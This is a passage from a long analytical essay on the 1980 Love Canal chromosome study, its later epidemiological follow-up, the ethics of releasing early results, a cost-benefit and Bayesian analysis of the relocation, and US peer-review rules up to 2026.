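The first reason matters because damaged lymphocytes eventually die, and the CDC warned that chemical damage might not last as long as radiation damage. If, for illustration, half the damaged cells disappeared every two years, a person who left a house beside the canal in August 1978 would have had about 30 per cent of the extra damage left by early 1982, and a person who left in May 1980 a little over half. The people with the highest exposure had therefore had the longest time to recover.

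Fading is a weaker explanation for the 17 people whom Picciano had tested, because most of their samples were taken less than two years apart. It could still explain why some fragments were not found. The higher estimate from Shaw's count was about 1.4 fragments per 100 cells in the eight people affected. If that rate had fallen by half, a scorer who examined 100 cells from each person would have found a fragment in only about four of the eight.

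Nineteen of the 36 did not take part in the retest. A random sample of 17 would probably have included about four of the eight people with fragments, and the chance of it including none would have been about 1 in 400. But the 17 who took part had volunteered, so they were not a random sample. People with alarming results might have been especially keen to have them checked, or so distrustful of the government that they stayed away.

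The lack of exposure measurements mattered most for people from the outer streets. The EPA tested air, soil and water there from August to October 1980, and 90 per cent of the samples contained no detectable chemicals or only traces. But the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, judged the sampling inadequate to reveal the pattern of contamination in *Habitability of the Love Canal Area* (1983). It concluded that nobody could say whether unsafe levels existed in the area. If some of the people in the retest had taken in very little of the chemicals, including them would have made any effect on the others harder to detect.

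Better evidence of exposure came from blood serum that the state had stored since the late 1970s. Scientists tested serum from 373 residents decades later for eight chemicals. Austin and colleagues (2011) reported in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* that three of the chemicals were present in most people. Two of the three, both chlorinated benzenes, were at higher levels in those who had lived closest to the canal. The nearest residents therefore probably absorbed chemicals from the dump, but nobody knows whether they absorbed enough to break chromosomes.

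The retest is good evidence that residents did not have a large excess of chromosome damage in early 1982, but weaker evidence about 1980. It could not prove that the cells Picciano had examined were normal. However, his study had never established an excess that the retest needed to disprove, and the retest left his claim without support.

### Cancer, birth weight and growth in the 1980s

In 1981 Janerich and colleagues published a comparison of cancer rates in the 25 census tracts of Niagara Falls from 1966 to 1977. According to a summary by Gensburg and colleagues, men in the tract that contained Love Canal had 1.7 times as many respiratory cancers as expected from state rates, and women had twice as many. But respiratory cancers were also unusually common in other tracts and in the city as a whole. Nine other kinds of cancer showed no excess. The study had no data on smoking, and it ended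 too soon to detect most cancers that chemicals might have caused in families who arrived in the 1960s or 1970s.

The evidence on babies was more troubling. In 1984, two state researchers, Vianna and Polan, reported that significantly more babies with low birth weight had been born along the old stream beds between 1940 and 1953, a period covering mostly the years of dumping, but not later. A 1985 study by Lynn Goldman and colleagues covered births from 1963 to 1980. *Was Anyone Harmed at Love Canal?* (1992), an article in the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, gives the study's rates of low birth weight as 16 per cent along the stream beds, 10 per cent in the rest of the neighbourhood and 4.8 per cent in a control area.

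Austin and colleagues, who worked on the state's later follow-up, describe the same two studies differently. They write that neither found an excess over outside controls, although both found more small babies in "wet" homes than in "dry" ones. The newsletter's figures cover only single-family houses, so the difference may come from whether one counts tenants. Both accounts support a version of Beverly Paigen's idea that houses on the old stream beds were worse. Her explanation, that chemicals had flowed along those beds, has held up less well. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports that workers who dug up the largest stream bed found no sign of such flow along the bottom. They did find scattered, low-level contamination in the fill, which suggests that builders had used contaminated soil.

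Paigen and her colleagues also measured 493 Love Canal children and 428 controls. The technicians did not know where each child lived, a precaution her 1979 survey had lacked. The 172 children who had been born at Love Canal and had spent at least three-quarters of their lives there were significantly shorter for their age than the controls. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reports that parents' height, nutrition, income and birth weight did not explain the gap, and that the effect was stronger in children who had lived there longer. This is some of the better evidence that the neighbourhood harmed people, because neither the children nor the technicians could easily have biased a height measurement. However, families beside a chemical dump may differ from other families in ways the researchers did not measure.

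Biased reporting also cannot explain the results of a study of voles, wild rodents that lived around the canal. After weaning, voles next to the dump lived for an average of 23.6 days, compared with 48.8 days for voles about a kilometre away. The voles next to the dump also had chlorinated chemicals in their bodies that the distant voles lacked. But voles live in the soil, so they were probably exposed to much more contamination than people in the houses above.

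### The state's long follow-up

In 1996 the state health department began to trace the 6,181 people it had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. The EPA's final settlement with Hooker's successor, Occidental, paid for part of the work. The researchers matched names to cancer and death records up to the end of 1996 and compared the numbers of cancers and deaths with those expected among people of the same age and sex in New York State outside New York City. A ratio of 1 in the table means no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data.

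| Outcome | Cases | Ratio to expected number | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 304 | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Lung and airway cancer | 57 | 1.10 | 0.83–1.42 |
| Bladder cancer | 23 | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 12 | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |
| All deaths | 725 | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 126 | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury and poisoning | 62 | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |

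The residents had slightly fewer cancers than expected, which makes a large overall increase by 1996 unlikely but does not rule out an increase in particular cancers. Bladder and kidney cancer deserve the most attention because the researchers had identified them as cancers the canal's chemicals might cause. The residents had 35 cases of the two combined, compared with about 24 predicted from state rates, a gap that chance would produce about 2 times in 100. That is suggestive, but the researchers examined many cancers, and combining the two that happened to be high overstates the evidence.

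Smoking probably does not account for the extra bladder and kidney cancers. Among the residents, people who had ever smoked had 6.5 times the risk of respiratory cancer but only 1.4 times the risk of bladder or kidney cancer. If smoking had caused the extra bladder and kidney cancers, lung cancer should have risen by much more than 10 per cent. But if the canal were responsible, one would expect the risk of bladder and kidney cancer to rise with the number of years people had lived close to it, and it did not. Gensburg and colleagues found about 17 times the usual risk among people exposed as children, but this estimate was based on two cases and had a confidence interval of 3 to 99.

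The excess of heart attacks disappeared when the researchers compared residents with the rest of Niagara County, so it may reflect something about the region or how its doctors fill in death certificates. The excess of deaths from injury and poisoning remained, and was largest among women, who had nearly twice the expected number, mainly from road accidents and suicide. Gensburg and colleagues suggested that chemicals might have affected the nervous system, or that the stress of the contamination, the official investigations and the relocation might have led to drinking and risky behaviour. They could not tell which explanation was right, or whether the canal was responsible.

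The last part of the follow-up covered 1,799 births to 980 women between 1960 and 1996. Austin and colleagues found significantly more premature births than expected among women living at Love Canal, and a lower proportion of boys among children conceived there. Boys born between 1983 and 1996 had more birth defects than expected, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In 2008, as in 1980, the public heard some of the more alarming estimates before it could see how uncertain they were. ABC News' *Love Canal's Lethal Legacy Persists* reported from an unreleased study that residents had a higher risk of kidney, bladder and lung cancer, and that women whose mothers had been exposed while pregnant had double the risk of reproductive problems. The published confidence intervals for all three cancers included 1, and there were only 10 per cent more lung cancers than expected.

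Scott (2008) reported in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* that Lois Gibbs called the state's work a "final whitewash" and that former residents complained it had left many people out. The complaint about missing people was justified. Gensburg and colleagues estimated that they had included about 95 per cent of those who lived in the area in the 1970s but only 60 per cent of those there in the 1960s, and probably a smaller share from the years of open dumping. They also had no data on cancers from before 1979. Half of the people they followed were still under 50 in 1996, so most of the group's cancers had not yet occurred.

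### Chromosome damage as a predictor of cancer

By 1980 nobody had followed large numbers of healthy people to see whether those with more chromosome aberrations later got more cancer. Researchers in the Nordic countries and Italy began publishing such studies in the 1990s. According to the review *Epidemiological evaluation of cytogenetic biomarkers as potential surrogate end-points for cancer*, the early results, together with Czech data, suggested that people with many aberrations had about twice the usual risk of cancer. Larger studies found a weaker link.

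The largest study, *Chromosomal aberration frequency in lymphocytes predicts the risk of cancer* (Bonassi, Norppa and colleagues, 2008), pooled data on 22,358 people from 11 countries, who were followed for an average of 10.1 years. Compared with people who had few aberrations, the middle group had 1.31 times the risk of cancer and the top group had 1.41 times the risk. People with ring chromosomes had 2.22 times the risk (confidence interval 1.34 to 3.68). *Chromosomal aberrations and SCEs as biomarkers of cancer risk* (Norppa and colleagues, 2006) found that the link did not depend on the time between the test and the cancer, so undetected tumours were probably not causing the aberrations. Sister chromatid exchanges did not predict cancer.

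These results partly support Picciano. He was right that a group with more aberrations is likely to have more cancer, and Arthur Bloom's remark that breaks were "by no means a harbinger" of cancer now looks too strong as a statement about groups. Ring chromosomes, which a federal official had called "ominous," also turned out to matter. But neither the official nor Picciano had good evidence that Love Canal residents had more chromosome damage of any kind than other people.

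The later researchers also guarded against differences between laboratories. In *Chromosomal Aberrations in Lymphocytes of Healthy Subjects and Risk of Cancer* (2005), Rossner, Boffetta and colleagues studied 11,834 Czechs, mostly workers, whose samples came from 15 laboratories. All the laboratories followed the same protocol and scored the samples blind, but the researchers still ranked each person only against others from the same laboratory.

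The Czech study also found that risk varied with the type of damage. People with at least one chromosome-type aberration, such as a ring or a break through both chromatids, had 1.24 times the cancer risk of people without one. Breaks in a single chromatid made almost no difference, with a ratio of 1.02, and the laboratories did not count gaps. These findings cast further doubt on the chromatid breaks in Picciano's count, many of which Shaw had read as gaps. The Czech estimates may be somewhat low because officials tried to reduce the risks to workers with high counts, which could have prevented some cancers.

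For one person, the increase is small. About 4 in 100 of the Czech subjects developed cancer over nearly ten years. If that is the risk for someone with few aberrations, a 1.41-fold increase raises it to between 5 and 6 in 100. Even if all 11 residents whom Picciano called abnormal had belonged in the top group, one would expect about 0.2 extra cancers among them in a decade. A doctor who told them only that their chance of cancer was higher would have left out the most useful fact, that the increase was small.

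Bonassi and colleagues also found that the link was about the same whether or not people had been exposed to carcinogens. A high count therefore does not show that chemicals caused the damage, and it may partly reflect how well a person's cells repair DNA. This weakens the advice the EPA's doctors gave parents in May 1980. Moving away could have reduced any harm from further exposure, but an abnormal result did not mean that the canal had caused the risk or that leaving would remove it.

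The pooled studies counted only cancers, so they do not support the part of Picciano's warning about miscarriages and birth defects. Women at Love Canal had more premature births than expected, but nobody has shown that the mothers of those babies had more chromosome damage than other women.

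## The dispute over whether the result should have been released

The retest cannot show whether the EPA should have released Picciano's result, because officials had to decide in May 1980 with what they knew then. Arguments about the release also tend to mix several decisions that can be judged separately. The EPA ordered a study without controls, told 36 people their results, announced the findings to the public and then helped to move about 700 families.

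### Ordering a study without controls

An agency can easily cancel or redesign a study before anyone gives blood. Once it has alarming results about identifiable people, it can do harm either by publishing them or by withholding them. The EPA's own actions in January had left it with only these bad choices by May, which is the best argument for the Thomas panel's view that the agency should never have launched the study.

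Steegmann, who had worked with Paigen, thought critics were judging rough field research by clinical and laboratory standards. If a neighbourhood has only 500 households, he wrote, researchers have to make do with 500. He also doubted that the panel was qualified, because he found none of its members among the 88 people who published reports on 26 toxic waste sites between 1980 and 1990. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most of those reports must have come out after the panel had finished.

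According to Steegmann, Allan Mazur also criticized the panel's report, which he found arrogant, short of evidence and effective mainly at damaging reputations. Fortunato notes in a review that Mazur's 1998 book, *A Hazardous Inquiry*, tells the story from the perspectives of its key players.

Neither criticism is an adequate defence of the chromosome study. A shortage of residents can excuse a small study, but not the omission of controls that would have cost about $10,000. Steegmann's defence is much stronger for Paigen's unfunded volunteer survey than for a federal agency preparing a $124.5 million lawsuit.

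The panel was writing about Barron's nerve tests when it warned that ambiguous pilot results do more harm than good, and it limited the warning to observations "under these circumstances". Time dropped those three words when it quoted the sentence, which made the warning sound like a rule for all research. Such a rule would have prevented the study the EPA most needed, a small comparison to find out how often Picciano's fragments appear in unexposed people.

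The Christian Science Monitor's charge of "advocacy science" is a weaker argument against the study than it seems, because almost everyone who did or paid for research at Love Canal had a stake in the answer. The EPA was suing Hooker, the state had already decided which families could leave, and Paigen was advising the homeowners. Disqualifying everyone with a stake would have left hardly anyone to do the work. Controls and blind scoring exist partly so that people with a stake can produce results their opponents will accept. The EPA's fault was leaving out these protections when it had an obvious reason to want a particular answer.

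Mazur thought the research as a whole looked "more like a prizefight than a search for truth". Steegmann replied that it was a search for truth in the face of adversity. The chromosome study supports Mazur's view more than Steegmann's, since Picciano and the HHS panel spent a night fighting over who could see the data.

### Telling the 36 residents

The people who had given blood had a strong claim to their results because they could not see or measure the danger themselves and depended on specialists to do so. Adeline Levine, a Buffalo sociologist who interviewed residents for about three years, made this dependence a theme of her 1982 book *Love Canal: Science, Politics, and People*. In a passage that Coppolino (1983) quoted in a student magazine, she called Love Canal "a conceptual event" because people could easily overlook or deny its physical signs.

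Residents had also had bad experiences waiting for officials to share information. Thomson (2016), in *Toxic Residents*, found that blood samples, medical records and air readings had repeatedly disappeared while in the state's possession. One mother never received her family's blood results. Luella Kenny, a research scientist whose seven-year-old son had died of kidney failure, waited months for his autopsy report. If the EPA had held back the chromosome results, residents would have had good reason to think it was treating them the same way.

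Paigen told Time in October 1980 that it would have been unethical to put her own survey "into a drawer and forget it". Her argument is even stronger for tests of people's own blood. She returned to the dispute in *Controversy at Love Canal* (1982), published in the Hastings Center Report, a journal of medical ethics.

The strongest argument against releasing the result is that the test could not tell residents anything about their own health. A doctor who told a woman that her chromosomes were damaged, but could not say whether people in another town had the same damage, would frighten her without telling her whether the damage was unusual.

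Officials had made the mistake of giving residents results without explaining what they meant before. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, retell a story from Lois Gibbs's memoir in which the health department gave residents unexplained figures in 1978. A divorced mother of three sick children looked at the numbers, began to cry and asked whether she was going to die. Thomson describes how a state scientist told a resident, Eileen Matsulavage, that the readings in her house were quite high and that she should seal the basement door with rags. When she asked whether the house was safe to live in, the scientist said that this was a personal decision. The EPA's doctors did much the same in May 1980, with a more frightening result and advice that most families could not afford to follow.

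These stories show why results should be explained properly, but they do little to justify hiding them. A proper explanation need not have taken long. Even with a wasted trip to Houston, the HHS panel rejected Picciano's written report within two days of setting out. If the EPA had sent the report to the same eight scientists on 14 May, its doctors could probably have known the main objection before they met the first family on 17 May.

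### Telling everybody else

After the leak of 16 May, the EPA no longer had full control over whether to release the result. Once the local news had reported the figure of 11 in 36, silence would have looked like a cover-up. Even without the leak, the neighbours had an interest in the findings, because many of them had the same chemicals under their streets. Steegmann concluded from the crisis that secrecy is a bad idea for officials and that journals publish too slowly to help them. The full report of the retest, for example, came out nearly four years after families had begun to leave.

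Publicity may also have been the only way to get better research, which the White House budget office had refused to fund. But the announcement made that research harder to do. According to Steegmann, a federal official asked the medical school at Buffalo to direct a health study in the spring of 1980, and its dean put together a team. The agencies then disagreed over who should lead. The chromosome scare helped to convince residents that no scientists except Paigen's group knew what they were doing, and the scientists came to think it almost impossible to work under such pressure. Steegmann, a member of the team, blamed rivalry between agencies and the change of president as well as the scare.

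That summer the Love Canal Homeowners Association refused to take part in any more government testing. Thomson traces the boycott mainly to the state's mishandling of residents' health data, though it also seems to support the Thomas panel's warning that the EPA had destroyed their trust. The chromosome study worsened a distrust that already existed. In January 1980, when Picciano's study began, Gibbs had already written to the health commissioner that residents did not want her to give anyone their health information. They hoped to "get back" at his department by withholding it.

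The strongest objection to a public announcement is that corrections rarely reach everyone who heard it. Science News' *Chromosome Changes in Love Canal Victims* (1980) appeared in the 24 May issue, three days after the HHS panel had said that nobody could infer anything from the study. The magazine ran the headline "Love Canal: No Chromosome Changes Seen" three years later, on 28 May 1983. Some writers never took in the corrections. Thomson, a historian, wrote that the EPA had announced chromosome breakage in a "statistically significant" number of residents, although Picciano had found no significant difference in ordinary breaks. ACOEL's 2021 post also states as fact that a significant percentage of residents in the outer rings had chromosome damage.

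More careful wording might not have calmed people much either. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) describe an experiment that asked people how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described vividly, people offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people asked for about the same payment to face a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to face a certain one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite Love Canal as an example of the same neglect of probability in government and law. But the EPA told residents only that their risk was higher, not by how much, so we can't know whether they would have ignored a probability if they had been given one.

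The Thomas panel attacked the release, but it also wanted the public to have the facts even when they were incomplete. These positions are consistent, because the EPA could have announced what Picciano had seen and added that he had tested nobody else for comparison. The claim that residents were at greater risk of cancer went beyond the facts, even with the cautions the EPA attached to it.

If the agency had announced the missing controls first, it would also have weakened the suspicion of a whitewash, because the HHS panel would have been confirming what the agency had already said. Some fear would have remained because, as Gibbs said, the evacuation itself frightened people. Residents had reason to think the government would not move 700 families over nothing.

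### The availability cascade

Kuran and Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, made Love Canal the longest of their three examples of an availability cascade. They began from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a belief, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible to the next person who hears it. People may adopt the belief because they assume that others know more than they do (an informational cascade) or go along with it in public to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Kuran and Sunstein called activists who try to start or extend this process "availability entrepreneurs" and treated Gibbs as a leading one.

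Repetition can mislead even sensible people, because they may count the same evidence several times. Suppose a report should double a resident's odds that her neighbourhood is dangerous. She hears about it from five neighbours, does not realise that they all heard the same broadcast, and doubles the odds each time. Her odds end up 32 times as high as before, instead of twice as high.

Kuran and Sunstein gave the chromosome study one paragraph in their account. They wrote that it was scientifically flawed, that someone leaked it before the EPA had reviewed it, and that the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Reporters then returned to Love Canal, and a resident with an abnormal result sobbed on national television that she "just wanted to be a housewife". They added that no later study had linked the chromosome changes to the contamination.

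The idea of a cascade fits the spread of the story across the country quite well, but the neighbourhood less well. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that there is no cascade when many people react independently to the same event. Most residents heard the result from the television news or the EPA, so they did not need to copy their neighbours to be afraid. The growth of the crowd on 19 May, from about 100 people to about 500, looks more like a cascade, although many of those people had wanted to leave for two years.

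Fear of disapproval also does not appear to have silenced the study's critics. The HHS panel rejected it within days, and *Science* called it botched within a month. Politicians had more to lose than scientists by resisting the residents, especially in an election year, so social pressure may better explain the politicians' behaviour.

Kuran and Sunstein also got the order of events wrong. Governor Carey created his panel two weeks after the emergency declaration, and it reported a week after Carter had signed the bill for permanent relocation. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that Carey set up the panel in early 1980, that it endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, and that its findings had no appreciable influence on what followed. A reader would think that Carter had moved the families in defiance of it. The HHS panel would have supported their argument much better, since the government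 moved the families on the day it reported, but they left it out.

Their larger claim was that Love Canal had never been shown to be a significant risk to anyone. They cited a 1982 EPA study that found no contamination in the area, but in 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had judged its sampling inadequate. They also wrote that state follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends, although in 1984 state researchers had reported more small babies than expected along the old stream beds. The evidence of harm was limited and disputed, but that did not show the risk was small.

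The theory explains how a belief spreads, and a true belief can spread the same way as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein accepted this and wrote that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also admitted in a footnote that they were using a vivid story to persuade readers that such stories are powerful.

"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" proposes "circuit breakers" to slow such cascades, including more peer review and a congressional committee to compare risks. It suggests that the committee might have limited Superfund, for which Congress had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Neither proposal would necessarily have helped in May 1980. Experts reviewed the chromosome study quickly and competently, but they did so after the announcement, and their review had no effect on the relocation.

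### Whether moving the families was worth the cost

The relocation could have been a good decision even if the study was worthless. The first estimate of its cost, $3 million to $5 million for some 2,500 people, comes to $1,200 to $2,000 each. Let C be the cost per person, V the value of avoiding one case of serious harm, and p the amount by which moving lowers a person's chance of that harm. Moving is worth its cost if p × V is greater than C, so the break-even point is

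p = C / V

The table gives the break-even point for two illustrative values of V. It also shows the estimate of about $30 million that included buying the homes.

| Cost counted | Cost per person | Break-even p if V is $100,000 | Break-even p if V is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary move, low estimate | $1,200 | 1.2% | 0.12% (about 1 in 830) |
| Temporary move, high estimate | $2,000 | 2% | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
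| Temporary move and purchase of homes | $12,000 | 12% | 1.2% (about 1 in 83) |

If avoiding a death or a severe birth defect was worth $1 million, the temporary move had to spare 1 person in 500 to justify its cost. A federal report had put residents' risk of cancer as high as 1 in 10. If that was right, a year away had to remove only a fiftieth of the risk. If the true risk was far lower, or if most of the harm had already happened, the move cost more than it was worth. The permanent move had to do at least six times as much good to justify its cost, although part of that money compensated owners for houses that had lost their value.

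An official also needed to know whether Picciano's result should change her estimate of p. Suppose that before hearing it she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the outer streets were dangerous, and that if they were, a year away would spare 2.5 per cent of people. Then p is 10 per cent of 2.5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. At $1 million per case, the expected benefit is $2,500 per person, which is more than the cost of the temporary move.

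Bayes' rule gives the chance of danger after a test result. Let q be the chance beforehand, a the chance of getting that result if the streets are dangerous, and b the chance of getting it if they are safe. The new chance is

q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

If the result is equally likely either way, a equals b, so they cancel out and the answer is q. For instance, if a and b are both 30 per cent, the answer is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.27), which is 10 per cent again. The official should still value the move at $2,500 per person, so she should still approve it. She would have had the same reason to approve it the day before the study arrived, and no reason to cancel it when the HHS panel rejected the study.

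A controlled study could have changed her mind. A result three times as likely in a dangerous neighbourhood as in a safe one would have raised the chance of danger from 10 to 25 per cent, and the benefit of moving to about $6,250 per person. A result three times as likely in a safe neighbourhood would have lowered the chance to under 4 per cent and the benefit to about $900, less than even the low estimate of the cost. By leaving out the controls, the EPA lost the chance to learn whether it was about to spend millions of dollars unnecessarily.

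Picciano's defenders could object that nobody knew that a equalled b, and they would be right, because without controls nobody knew either number. An official might have thought there was a one in five chance that Picciano's memory of other slides was a good guide, and that if it was, the result was three times as likely in a dangerous neighbourhood as in a safe one. She would then have raised her estimate from 10 to about 13 per cent. The result made the front page, but it would have changed her estimate only slightly, and she did not need it to justify the move.

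The calculation leaves out some harms. Steegmann later met a man who had stayed in the neighbourhood and believed that panic had destroyed a beautiful community. The calculation also cannot show that moving the families was the best use of the money. Kuran and Sunstein pointed out that smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and argued that the sums later spent on waste sites could have saved far more lives elsewhere. This objection applies more strongly to the billions for Superfund than to the $5 million for people whom the government's own doctors had told to move.

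Steegmann suspected that members of the Thomas panel would have urged any relatives at Love Canal to leave, "shaky though the evidence may have been". He meant this as a criticism, but the advice would have been consistent with their report, because a doctor can think that a study proves nothing and still advise a relative to move away from a chemical dump.

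## Rules and experience with early release since 1980

The EPA had no formal policy on peer review when it announced Picciano's results, and it did not adopt one for another 13 years. The policy grew out of a general complaint about the agency's science. In 1991 the head of the EPA asked a panel of outside academics to examine that science. According to *Peer Review* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the panel found the science uneven and said that EPA rules therefore appeared to lack strong scientific support. The panel wanted one review process for every scientific product behind a regulation.

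The EPA issued a policy in 1993, reaffirmed it in 1994 and expanded it in 1995. In September 1996 the auditors published a second report, subtitled "EPA's Implementation Remains Uneven". The agency published a handbook in 1998 to show its staff how to carry out the policy, and the administrator signed an updated policy in January 2006, according to the EPA's *Release of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Third Edition* (2006).

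Under the fourth edition of the EPA's *Peer Review Handbook* (2015), a contractor's work, such as the Biogenics study, should get the same degree of review as work by the EPA's own staff, and the EPA should arrange that review independently of the contractor. Under that rule, Picciano could not have demanded a seat on the panel for his former colleague. The handbook also exempts press releases from review but treats the data behind them as candidates for it. However, the handbook is only guidance and nobody can enforce it in court.

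### The 2004 bulletin and urgent findings

Other agencies had their own policies or none until December 2004, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued rules for the whole government. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires an agency to have specialists review "influential" scientific information before releasing it. Information is influential if the agency can reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The reviewers must not have helped produce the work. The agency must check them for conflicts of interest and publish their names and their report.

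Stricter rules apply to broad scientific assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel or controversial. The agency must then choose reviewers from outside its own staff, with rare exceptions, and answer their criticisms in writing. A single study of 36 people would probably fall under the ordinary rules, which let an agency send a report to several experts and collect their written comments.

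The bulletin has several exceptions that could have covered the Biogenics study. It does not count press releases or letters to individuals as dissemination, so the EPA could have told the 36 residents their results without any review. It also excludes material that an agency distributes only in legal proceedings, so it probably would not have applied if the government had kept the study for its case against Hooker.

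The most important exemption from review covers health and safety findings that the agency considers time-sensitive. OMB's first draft, in September 2003, gave an OMB official the power to waive review. COGR, an association of research universities, reported wide concern that agencies would be unable to respond to a health threat in time. OMB (2004) added the exemption in a revised draft the following April. The final version also lets an agency head waive or postpone review for a compelling reason.

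OMB's one example of an urgent finding was the results of a recent clinical trial that experts had adequately reviewed before it began. Reviewing a trial in advance is a sensible way to combine speed with caution. Reviewers can examine the controls, sample size and planned analysis while nobody is waiting for an answer, and only the results are new when the trial ends. The Thomas panel had asked for the same kind of early review in 1980.

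But the early review appears only in the example. The exemption requires only that the agency decide the release is time-sensitive, and the EPA left the example out when it copied the exemption into the 2015 handbook. An official facing the situation of May 1980 could therefore call Picciano's findings urgent and publish them even though nobody had reviewed the study's design. Under the exemption, she would not need to have that release reviewed, though a later release of the same findings would not automatically be exempt. If she postponed the review instead, the bulletin would require her to hold it as soon as practicable afterwards.

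The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* (2005) noted soon after the bulletin's publication that it was unclear how much discretion agencies would have over when to hold a review and what kind to hold. The bulletin requires each agency to report every year how often it waived or postponed reviews, but not how often it used the exemption for urgent findings, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials rely on that exemption.

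### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that lists nine qualities government science must have. Such science must, for example, be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, subject to unbiased peer review and free of conflicts of interest. The order does not mention the 2004 bulletin or an exception for urgent health findings. The bulletin's exception seems to survive, because the EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science*, published in January 2026, still describes the bulletin as the basis for the agency's list of planned reviews.

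For a case like Love Canal, the largest change is in what officials say in public. The order requires officials to stay consistent with the analysis and state the degree of uncertainty when they communicate scientific information. It makes no exception for press releases, which the bulletin does not cover. Agencies must also hold their contractors to the same rules as far as practicable. Under the order, the official who told reporters in 1980 that fewer than 1 per cent of normal people had such abnormalities would have had to add that nobody had measured the rate.

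Guidance from the White House science office goes further. It tells agencies to require appropriate controls and adequate samples, and to discourage claims that extend well beyond the data (OSTP, 2025). It also says that independent experts should review research proposals before an agency awards a grant or contract. The bulletin recommended early review but required review only before release.

The order's enforcement provisions are more controversial. Each agency must put a senior political appointee in charge of judging alleged violations and correcting scientific information. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up this process but does not have to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump’s Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* argues that this lets politicians decide when a finding needs correcting. The advocacy group opposes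 the administration, but the text of the order supports the group's reading.

In May 1980, an appointee with such a power could have made the EPA withdraw its claim about normal people, or could have protected the lawsuit against Hooker by overruling an EPA scientist who objected to the study. The HHS panel's verdict carried weight partly because the panel's members did not answer to the agency they were criticising.

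The order also suspended newer protections by requiring agencies to return to the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021 until they had written new ones. The EPA had released an updated policy on 16 January 2025, four months before the order, but its January 2026 report cites the 2012 policy.

Nobody has yet shown what difference the order makes. The EPA's second report under it, also called *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), covers the six months to the end of January 2026. The agency was still developing its training and its measures of success, and after a reorganisation it had appointed new peer-review coordinators, partly to fill vacant posts. It has had a peer-review policy for more than 30 years, but the policy depends on having staff to run the reviews.

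### Giving people their own results

The bulletin excludes letters to individuals, so it leaves open whether researchers should tell people their own results. In the United States, that question falls mainly under the rules for medical laboratories and research on human subjects. Under a 1988 law, laboratories need federal certification to report results for use in diagnosis or treatment. Many research laboratories are not certified, so for years their scientists usually did not give participants their results.

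In *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* (2018), a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine asked researchers to decide study by study whether to return results, rather than follow a general rule for or against it. The case for returning a result is stronger when the result is more valuable to the participant and returning it is more feasible. A result can be valuable because it matters to the participant personally, even if a doctor could do nothing with it. The committee also wanted research laboratories to adopt a quality system that outsiders could check, so that participants could trust that a result was accurate and was theirs.

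The Biogenics study does well on two of these tests. The residents badly wanted their results, and it was easy to reach 36 people in one neighbourhood. It fails on laboratory quality because no second scorer had confirmed the counts. The committee also wanted researchers to plan the return of results before enrolling anyone, and to explain the limits of each result when they deliver it.

How people respond to a result depends heavily on whether it points to something they can do. In Bangladesh, where natural arsenic contaminates many wells, a team tested household wells and gave families the results. *Can Information Alone Change Behavior?* (Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues, 2007) reported that learning a well was unsafe raised a household's chance of switching to another within a year by 37 percentage points. The families who switched spent about 15 times as long fetching water.

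Those families had a measured level, an official limit and often a safer well within walking distance, while a Love Canal resident with an abnormal result had none of these. Even good exposure information can cause harm, though. Other economists later found higher child mortality among Bangladeshi households that had reason to abandon contaminated wells, and suggested that some had switched to water with more germs.

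A randomised trial of genetic testing is closer to the situation of the 36, because some of its participants also learned of a risk that doctors could not remove. Green, Roberts and colleagues studied 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009). Some learned whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk, and the others did not. Over the following year, the two groups had almost identical average scores for anxiety and depression.

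This is good evidence that people can cope with worrying and uncertain results, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had screened out people with severe anxiety or depression, counsellors explained the test beforehand, and the link between the gene and the disease was well established. In a further analysis of the trial, about half of the carriers said a year later that they had changed their habits to prevent Alzheimer's, compared with about a quarter of non-carriers. Some took vitamins that nobody had shown to work. Parents at Love Canal were looking for the same kind of remedy when they asked the EPA's doctors about diets and vitamins.

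### Two early results in the pandemic

In 2020 scientists released early findings on a larger scale than ever before. Many posted preprints, papers that journals have not yet reviewed, on public websites such as bioRxiv and medRxiv. Staff at these sites screen preprints for obvious problems but do not check whether the conclusions are right.

On 31 January 2020, Pradhan and colleagues in Delhi posted *Uncanny Similarity of Unique Inserts in the 2019-nCoV Spike Protein to HIV-1 gp120 and Gag*. They had compared the new coronavirus with its relatives and found four short insertions in the protein it uses to enter cells. All four resembled parts of HIV, and the authors wrote that this was unlikely to be a coincidence. Many readers took the paper as evidence that someone had built the virus in a laboratory.

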